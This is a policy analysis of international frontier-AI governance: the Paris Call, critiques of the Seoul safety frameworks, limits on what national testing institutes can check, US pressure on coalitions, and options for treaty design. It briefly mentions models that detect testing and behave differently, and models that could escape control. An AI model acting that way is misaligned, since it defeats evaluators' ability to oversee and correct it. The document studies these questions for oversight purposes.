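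The frameworks were poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working with the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a lot by copying their competitors. Few had set a numerical limit on risk or said at what point they would pause development, which was central to the Seoul promise.

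The Future of Life Institute reached a similar judgement in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. No company got an overall grade above C+, and none got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Both groups want stricter safety rules, so they probably grade strictly. SaferAI's scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that.

Qualifiers can give a company room to dispute an alleged breach. Time magazine reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing full safety results alongside it. Google confirmed that it gave the UK's testing institute access only after the release, but maintained that it had honoured its commitments. It could defend that position because the Seoul companies had agreed to consider outside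 evaluations "as appropriate". The Paris Call uses almost the same wording.

Competition has since weakened some of the promises. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping alone. This reasoning has some merit, but a promise that lapses when rivals go ahead is of little use, because that is when it would matter most.

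Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had no framework in 2026, but legislators had gone further. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to write one. The Seoul commitments gave both a model to build on, which is perhaps their most important result. This suggests that a coalition should treat the Paris Call as a draft for its members' laws.

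Five of the Paris Call companies had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral was not among the twelve companies with a published framework at the end of 2025. The coalition could have asked every company to keep its Seoul promise before accepting a new one.

### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

The main public criticism came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which, according to Stanciuc, objected that the Paris Call cannot be enforced. The text contains no shared limits on risk, deadlines, or penalties. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies at least promised to stop at a risk threshold.

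CeSIA had argued for shared limits well before the meeting. Its project page on the funding site Manifund notes that companies set very different thresholds, and gives the example of a fivefold acceleration for OpenAI and a doubling for Anthropic. If each company chooses its own limit, the most permissive company may decide how much risk everybody faces. CeSIA also coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss.

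The same concern about competition leads CeSIA to prefer law. Its *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* argues for replacing voluntary commitments with binding ones, so that no company "has to choose between caution and survival". The retreats by OpenAI and Anthropic make this a strong argument. It is less clear who would pass the law, since the companies that matter most are in a country whose government rejects international rules.

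Macron argued for the Paris Call by saying that everyone present shared the diagnosis and had to act together. His priorities were independent and public evaluation, shared alerts and developer responsibility. The signatories also stressed the need for "tangible and immediate results", and a voluntary text can take effect at once. Supporters can add that no treaty on offer would have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that officials need common tests before they can write sensible limits into law.

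Some safety researchers seem to agree. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who co-wrote the harsh review of the Seoul frameworks, signed the Paris Call, and so did Yoshua Bengio for LawZero. Both presumably know how weak its wording is and think the Call can lead to something better.

CeSIA is right about the text, and Macron has a fair point about the alternatives. The coalition could test which point matters more by setting itself a short deadline, the 2027 Geneva summit. If the repository is open and contains comparable results by then, the Paris Call will have been useful. If companies are still deciding for themselves when evaluation is "appropriate", the coalition should stop collecting signatures and turn to market rules.

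### What the national testing institutes can check

The signatories of the Paris Call want an existing network of government testing institutes to help make evaluations comparable. The network grew out of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, supported closer scientific cooperation. Institutes from the EU and nine countries formed the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

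The network has no laboratory or inspectors of its own. Its members compare methods by running the same tests on the same model. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and also tested AI agents, including their ability to commit fraud or leak private data. These comparisons are necessary because small differences in how testers set up a model can change the result, and a developer could then dismiss one country's findings by pointing to another's.

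Meta had published the weights of that Llama model, so the institutes didn't need special permission to test it. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, but only because the companies agreed. The institutes noted that their time was limited. The network gives no member a right to see an unreleased model, choose when to test it or examine its weights, and it can't oblige the American institute to share what it learns.

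The table applies this to the main promises in the Paris Call.

| Promise by developers | What an institute can check from outside | What it would need to check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities and risks | Whether a released model can do more than the company reported | Early access, with the safeguards switched off |
| Support independent evaluation | Whether it received access, and when | A fixed rule on which models to submit, and how long before release |
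| Be able to shut down models | Almost nothing | A demonstration on the company's own systems |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that users or victims notice | Internal logs, and protection for employees who speak up |
| Monitor and manage risks internally | Whether the company has published its rules | Documents, interviews and records of past decisions |

Even full access would leave some uncertainty. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent, since better prompts or tools might bring it out. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

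The institutes can therefore check the capabilities of released models fairly well, but they can hardly check company conduct. The most useful improvement would be an agreement that companies give the institutes a minimum level of access, such as four weeks with a version of the model that has no safeguards, and that every member accepts one shared evaluation in return. The United States already belongs to the network, so its officials could help design the tests without signing the Paris Call.

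## Keeping the coalition together under pressure and rival offers

A power that stays out of an agreement can still weaken it by threatening the members, bargaining for an exemption, or offering the members a more attractive alternative. The United States has done all three since 2025, though it made its most serious threats over shipping and won its most important exemption in tax.

### The threats before the shipping vote

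In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit for each unit of energy they use, and tighten the limit over time. Ships over the limit would have to pay, and the money would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping. The members still had to adopt the framework by a two-thirds majority, which they planned to do that October.

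A week before the October vote, three members of Trump's cabinet said they were considering retaliation if the framework passed. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) lists higher port fees, sanctions, and a ban on ships entering American ports as possible measures. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) also lists visa restrictions. Trump then wrote that the United States would not adhere to the framework "in any way, shape, or form".

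On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the talks for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, which all have large merchant fleets, abstained.

If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 36 votes against would have defeated the framework. But a vote to adjourn let governments avoid the framework without rejecting a text they had approved six months earlier. Brazil's delegate warned that a delay would amount to rejection because so much of the text would need redrafting.

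American threats don't explain every change of position. China had just answered new US port fees with fees of its own, so it probably didn't vote out of fear. Some developing countries worried about shipping costs. The threats may have mattered more to Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas, which earn money by registering foreign-owned ships. Shipowners would have good reason to register elsewhere if a Panamanian flag kept them out of American ports.

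The pressure seemed to work less well in 2026. Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* (2026) reports that slightly more than half of the voting countries still wanted the framework as the basis for talks in May. Tristan Smith, a shipping expert at University College London who attended, thought countries were either paying less attention to the United States or better prepared for it. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework also survived the September talks largely intact.

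But a slight majority is well short of two thirds, and in December 2026 the members didn't vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The members will instead negotiate from a new outline, which would first require ships to comply in 2030.

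Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two tiers of emission limits with a single tier that splits later, and leaves the targets open. Shipping companies could also invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Even this version may not get enough votes. Tuvalu has said it may go to the International Court of Justice.

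An AI coalition can avoid some of these problems. Opponents had six months between approval and adoption to change governments' minds, so the coalition should sign its text as soon as it is finished. It should also prepare for retaliation. No group of states had promised to help a country that the United States punished, so each small government had to work out alone what it might lose by its vote. Coalition members could agree beforehand to share the losses, for example by opening their markets to a punished member's exports. Since 2023, an EU law has allowed joint countermeasures against economic coercion, but most small states have nothing similar.

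### The exemption from the global minimum tax

More than 140 countries belong to the group that negotiated a 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies through the OECD. If an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes a top-up of roughly $10 million. That country can collect the money first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. This last rule prevents a government from protecting its companies simply by staying out of the agreement.

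The United States objected to other countries taxing American companies in this way. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule, but dropped it after the G7 agreed to an exemption. Grant Thornton (2026) traces the final arrangement to that agreement.

The wider group accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. According to EY (2026), American groups no longer owe top-up taxes to any country except the one where they earned the profit. The official reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but none had qualified by the day of the announcement (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

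*The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) argues that the side-by-side system is flawed but better than abandoning the tax. This seems right, because American companies still pay the local top-up taxes and companies from everywhere else remain under the full rules. But a French company now faces rules that its American competitor doesn't, which gives French business a reason to ask for an exemption too.

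An AI exemption would probably treat American developers as compliant if they followed American rules. The Paris Call's reference to "competent national authorities" is already vague enough to allow this. The tax deal suggests that a coalition under pressure should keep its members' authority over their own markets. Each country gave up its claim to American profits earned elsewhere but can still tax those earned on its own territory. Similarly, each coalition member could keep its tests for models sold in its market and give up any claim over what developers do inside the United States.

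That concession would be riskier for AI than for tax, because a model can escape or be stolen before it goes on sale anywhere. The coalition should therefore ask for something in return, such as a published summary of the American tests, and let the exemption expire if the United States stops testing.

### What Pax Silica offers

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, when ten partners joined. Four were European (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU), five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the tenth was Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement.

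Partners can expect easier trade in chips and some American money, though not much so far. Tanner and colleagues describe a first call for proposals, of $1 million to $50 million each, for three projects. The money is meant for a system that tracks and speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs offices.

The June summit also produced the statement on AI opportunity. IANS reported more than 20 supporters that day, while Tanner and colleagues count 35, including the United States.

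A third text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed on 15 November. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it with the United States. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news article drawing on the Financial Times and Euronews, says the signatories agreed to cooperate against economic coercion and to reduce their reliance on any one source of supply. They also accepted shared responsibility for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports, power systems and digital platforms. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports.

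Some EU governments feared that these definitions would give Washington too much say over European technology policy. The European Commission wanted a footnote explaining that the American term "super intelligence" meant AI, since EU law uses "AI". The final text has such a footnote, but the Commission didn't get permission from EU governments in time to sign in San Francisco. American officials expected the Commission to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

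One of the five working groups under the declaration deals with policies that encourage innovation. A coalition should watch this group closely, because the United States could use it to ask partners to loosen their AI rules.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia among the reported founders. No major Western democracy signed.

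President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union. The training alone is a small offer, since it comes to 1,000 places a year for most of the world. Free Chinese models are probably worth more. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how Chinese officials and executives promoted these models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries during the UN's AI meetings in Geneva.

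| | What members get | What members accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Supply-chain projects and a small fund | Non-binding principles on trusted suppliers |
| AI opportunity statement | Closer ties with the United States | A pro-growth approach to AI rules |
| San Francisco Declaration | Working groups and cooperation against coercion | Shared responsibility for protecting technology and infrastructure |
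| WAICO | Training and cooperation centres | A Chinese-led forum for rules and standards |

All four also encourage members to rely on technology from the country in charge. The US State Department told Capelouto that China's promises of partnership lead to dependency. That warning is fair, but it applies to American offers too. Some officials are trying to avoid choosing between the two countries. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's technology commission, is developing a national system on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American models.

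### Whether membership changes what governments sign

Membership of Pax Silica, an American group, doesn't prevent a government from signing a voluntary safety text. Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom belong to it and also support the Paris Call. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration less than a week after the Paris meeting. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Call for Control in September. The European Commission, which had also joined in June, signed through its president.

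Pax Silica membership may discourage some governments from joining the Paris Call. South Korea and Singapore, both active in earlier safety work, signed in San Francisco but are not on the Paris lists. Neither is Panama, which asked the Security Council for global rules in September 2025 and joined Pax Silica nine months later. But France may not have invited these governments, and many countries outside Pax Silica also stayed away from the Paris Call.

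Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a September CSIS report that found many middle powers "joining everything". They can do this because none of these groups demands much yet. A government would have to choose only if its commitments conflicted, for example if a safety agreement required it to block an untested American model while its American partners expected it to keep its market open. The coalition could make that choice easier by stating in its agreement that members remain free to join supply-chain groups.

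### China's position on the UN

China says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". After the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "exclusive blocs" and called AI a common asset of humanity. Chinese officials say WAICO is consistent with this position. The organisation invokes the principles of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing.

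Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, describes two ways to interpret WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding. In the second, WAICO's training and computing support closely match Guterres's proposed global AI fund, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do.

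Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is closer to the first reading. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she calls WAICO a way to compete with the United States and bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier technology organisations had little success, and wants to see a wider range of members before she believes in this one.

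China's support for the UN is probably sincere in one respect, because developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly and often agree with China about access to AI. The support also commits China to little while the UN's work on AI is voluntary. A better test of that support would be whether China let an outside body examine its models.

Observers also disagree about how seriously China takes the most severe risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said Xi's speech was, as far as she knew, the first time he had publicly mentioned the loss of control over AI. Graylin found that Chinese regulators still worry mainly about political content, and he expects proposals about loss of control to get little support. The speech is recent, so regulators may still follow it. For now, a coalition that wants Chinese cooperation would do better to start with biological,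 chemical and cyber misuse.

Several people Graylin met in Shanghai said, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, possibly linked to the UN. He recommends that other countries send observers to WAICO and join its technical work instead of boycotting it. This would take few resources, and the coalition would learn early if WAICO's standards were diverging from its own.

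### A club with penalties for outsiders

A coalition can also give outsiders a reason to join, and Barrett's model suggests it would need to do so to grow. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how penalties for outsiders might function in climate policy.

Nordhaus modeled a world of 15 regions, each of which could join a club whose members agreed to a minimum price on carbon emissions. Members placed the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff based on the emissions from making each product, which would put too little pressure on non-members because most of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export.

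Clubs without penalties lasted only if they did little more than their members would have done separately. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. More ambitious clubs needed heavier penalties, and at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff didn't produce full participation. In the model, small tariffs also benefit the members that impose them, by bringing in some income and pushing down the price of imports. Most other punishments hurt both sides, which makes the threat harder to believe.

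Size also matters, because a large club can keep growing under rules that would keep a small one from growing. Suppose joining would cost a country 0.2% of its national income, and it sells goods worth 10% of that income to club members. A 3% tariff on those goods would cost it up to 0.3%, so it should join. If the club were half as large and bought half as much, the tariff would cost at most 0.15%, and the country would stay out.

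An AI club without the United States would struggle to use tariffs to pressure it into joining. American exports of goods are worth only about 7% of the country's national income, so even a 3% tariff by every other country would cost it roughly 0.2% of that income. The United States would also retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't, and he proposed changing international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. The Trump administration would be very unlikely to agree to that, since it uses tariffs freely.

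An AI club would do better to withhold benefits that its members control:

- Members could recognise one another's tests, so that a developer that passed once could sell in every member's market.
- Governments could buy AI only from developers that had passed.
- Companies and researchers from member states could get cheap time on public computers.
- The capacity fund could be open only to governments that reported incidents.

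The club shouldn't withhold warnings about dangerous models from outsiders. If an outsider left a fault unfixed because nobody had warned it, members could be harmed too.

The coalition could also offer the first two benefits to companies whose governments stay out. OpenAI, for example, could take the coalition's test and sell to French hospitals regardless of Washington's view of the agreement. This would bring American models under the coalition's safeguards, which is what members need most, though it would not push the American government to join.

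### Whether the EU's rules can spread

The law professor Anu Bradford described a similar mechanism in a 2012 article and in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules. If making separate versions for other markets is too expensive or difficult, it follows the same rules everywhere, and the EU ends up regulating people outside its borders without a treaty. Companies that already follow EU rules at home may then ask their own governments to adopt them, so that competitors have to follow them too.

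Bradford argues that this happens only when five conditions are met. The market must be too large for companies to give up, and the regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules. The government must want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than investors' money. It must also be hard for a company to divide its product or production between markets.

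Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, so tests of the underlying model could protect everyone who uses it. But a company can easily switch off a feature in one region. Meta, for example, chose in 2024 not to offer some of its new models in the EU. Rules about how developers train and test models are therefore more likely to spread beyond Europe than rules about particular features or uses.

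The EU's AI Act is the obvious test of the theory. Its high-risk rules, which cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027.

The delay shows how much the effect depends on the government wanting strict rules. The EU still has a large market and capable regulators, but a company can't adopt European practice worldwide before Europe requires it. The delay also leaves other governments without results to study when deciding whether to copy the act. Businesses that prepared on time paid for compliance before their competitors did and may wait next time.

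The postponement of some AI Act rules is weak evidence against the Brussels effect for frontier AI, because those rules mostly concern local uses of AI, where the theory predicts the least influence. The act's duties for general-purpose models were not delayed and began to apply in August 2025. Google signed the EU's code of practice for such models that year, though it later stayed away from the Paris Call. Access to the European market probably influenced Google more than diplomacy did. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act.

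A coalition that relies on market access should set its testing rules early and keep to their start date. It could also require a vote of all members before anyone postpones a shared rule, which would reduce the risk of one government giving in to pressure.

### What middle powers can withhold

Chipmaking equipment gives the coalition leverage beyond market access. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and German companies supply some of the machines' most important parts. The machines are very hard to replace, and Graylin's Chinese contacts thought China was still about five years from a usable version of its own.

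The Dutch government would struggle to use this against the United States. The machines contain American parts, including the light source, so Washington could cut off supplies in return. Chipmakers would also keep using the machines they already own, at least until they needed repairs. Any shortage would eventually hurt the coalition's members, who buy the same chips. So far, the Netherlands has restricted exports of these machines to China, partly at American request. The San Francisco Declaration might make it even harder for the Dutch to act alone, because its signatories treat the security of such technology as a shared responsibility.

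Governments can also use data as leverage. Countries with national health systems have patient records that developers would like to use, and could limit access to companies that pass the coalition's tests. But a government can't take back data that a company has already used for training, and Chinese developers can get large amounts elsewhere. One firm told Graylin that it had free access in China to data covering about 300 million patients a year.

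Talent is the weakest of the three as a threat. Many researchers at American laboratories grew up or studied in other countries, but democracies can't order them home. A coalition can offer visas, research grants and computing time, although the best-equipped American companies can usually pay more.

The United States can use its own leverage much faster. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In June 2026, his government suddenly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models. Capelouto writes that the controls caused "massive disruptions" for foreign companies and governments that used the models. A hospital or ministry could lose its AI system in a day, while a shortage of Dutch machines might take years to affect American developers.

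Middle powers are therefore more likely to deter American threats than to force the United States into an agreement. They would deter those threats more effectively if they depended less on any one supplier. Open models help, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. But many of the best are Chinese, and officials Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of their undisclosed training data and their answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing. The coalition could test these models together and publish the results, which would help its members depend less on the United States without having to trust China.

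## Reaching the refusing power by other routes

The United States rejects global governance of AI, but in September 2026 it agreed with China to discuss AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents. A coalition can try to build on such direct deals. It can also work with the American companies and states that want safeguards, and write its agreement so that the United States can join part of it later.

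### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The deal grew out of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during economic consultations just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. There seems to be no public joint text. The White House described the visit in a fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and China published its own account in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The last row of the table covers the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

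| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions | AI always stays under human control, with no mention of military use |

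The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Neither account says what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American bank, Beijing could decide the break-in wasn't serious enough to report.

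The two sides apparently meant to settle such details in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggests they should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a say.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which Caixin published five days after the meeting, still carried a note that the exchange was due in November. Neither government seems to have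 announced a separate session by early December, though officials may have met quietly.

Even less of the military understanding is in writing. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow an army to let a drone choose a minor target by itself. China's report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By contrast,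 when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

The Biden administration also held AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not continue under the next president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that this was mainly because the talks were staffed by general diplomats who had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models, and that both governments still have this problem. In the US, Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff with little background in AI, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test models but can't regulate them. The new dialogue could fail for the same reason, even if both leaders want it to succeed.

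US officials were willing to discuss incident alerts and testing before release with their main rival, and these are the two measures a coalition would most want from the United States. The officials seem to object less to these subjects than to putting a multilateral body in charge of them.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A government bargains with other governments at one level and, at the other, with the legislators, companies and voters whose support it needs to carry out the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

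Suppose negotiators rate the strictness of a testing requirement from 0 to 10, and the coalition will accept nothing below 4. A US president would accept up to 6, but two thirds of the Senate would accept only up to 3, so no treaty is possible. If American companies then persuaded the Senate to accept up to 5, any requirement between 4 and 5 would pass.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can ask for a weaker text on the grounds that the Senate would reject anything stronger. The coalition should be wary of this argument, because weakening the text doesn't guarantee the votes. A government may want to keep a promise but be unable to get it approved at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol even though the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind, and never submitted it for ratification.

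Foreign demands can also strengthen people at home who already want the same policies. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that a minority inside each government had favoured these policies but couldn't have won without the international deal.

In the United States in 2026, some of the companies that an AI agreement would regulate want stricter rules than the president does, whereas usually the president wants an agreement and domestic groups hold it back. Putnam's model gives the chief negotiator a veto, so in the example above, a president who would accept nothing stricter than 1 could block a deal whatever the Senate thought. Wider support at home therefore matters only if it changes the president's mind, influences the next president, or produces safeguards without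 either president.

### Which American developments would help

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, would make international commitments easier, because the signatories ask for such a commitment directly and their companies can't easily replace them. Their employers had already taken a similar position. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

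Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants US law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

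Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping rules to protect themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a compulsory wait could stop a fast newcomer from overtaking the leaders. But the wait would also delay Anthropic, and outside testing would add little to the cost of training a frontier model. Company support may also have less influence in Washington than it seems. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House removed the new head of the government's testing centre after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

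A law like Amodei's would make international commitments much easier, because a president could join a testing agreement without the Senate's consent. Congress might decide that a national law was enough, but the coalition would still have most of what it wanted.

The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September is more likely to replace an international commitment than to lead to one. US officials can answer any foreign proposal by pointing to the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If those standards are public and specific, a coalition could compare them with its own. Otherwise, other governments will have to rely on the US government's account of what the auditors check.

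State law is a more dependable source of safeguards, because companies have to obey it. SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also explain how they take international standards into account in their safety frameworks. If the coalition helped to write such a standard, these developers would have to address it, even if the federal government rejected the coalition.

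California cannot sign a treaty, but it can cooperate with foreign governments. It linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued to end the arrangement and lost in federal court in 2020. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the state could also go first on AI and build trust with China before the federal government was ready. The coalition could start by agreeing with California on a shared format for incident reports. The coalition shouldn't rely on SB 53 alone, though, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

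### Ways to leave room for later entry

| Design | How the United States would take part | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | It joins whenever it chooses | France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 | It has no reason to hurry |
| Duties that wait for named states | Its ratification activates duties that others have already accepted | The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America | The duties may never start |
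| Standards without a treaty | Its agencies or companies adopt them | The Basel rules on bank capital | Each country can drop or change them |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Its tests count abroad, and foreign tests count at home | EU and US inspections of medicine factories | Each side depends on the other's inspectors |

The agreement should include open accession, which has almost no downside for the coalition. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in 1968, and they took 24 years to join. The coalition should also prevent a late arrival from undoing the rules, for example by letting members amend them by majority vote.

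Duties that take effect only once named states have joined would suit the separate protocol on dangerous models suggested earlier, but one state's absence can suspend them for everyone. The Latin American treaty avoided this by letting each member waive the conditions and accept its duties immediately. Most did, although Brazil and Chile waited until 1994.

That treaty also had a short protocol for outside powers, in which they promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United States ratified the protocol in 1971, although it could not join the treaty itself. An AI agreement could have a similar protocol, with a single promise to warn members about serious incidents. The United States has already agreed to a channel for such warnings with China, so US officials would find it hard to call this protocol global governance.

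A country can adopt technical standards without signing a treaty. Bank regulators agreed on the first Basel rules in 1988 without one, and American regulators applied them under their own authority. Because no treaty bound them, they could also delay or change later versions. For AI, standards would work best for test methods and incident report formats, which companies have their own reasons to share.

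Mutual recognition, one of the club benefits suggested earlier, would do the most to reach the refusing power. The EU and the United States promised in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the agreement did not work until they rewrote it in 2017. Each side needed evidence that the other's inspectors were good enough. Giving such trust too easily is dangerous. Other countries relied heavily on the American aviation regulator to check the Boeing 737 MAX, but the regulator had left much of the safety work to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes. A coalition should recognise American AI tests only if it can see the methods and repeat some of the tests.

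### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who use more than a set amount of computing to train a model would face audits of the model, their information security, and their governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The decision to pause would depend on the level of risk, not on which countries had joined.

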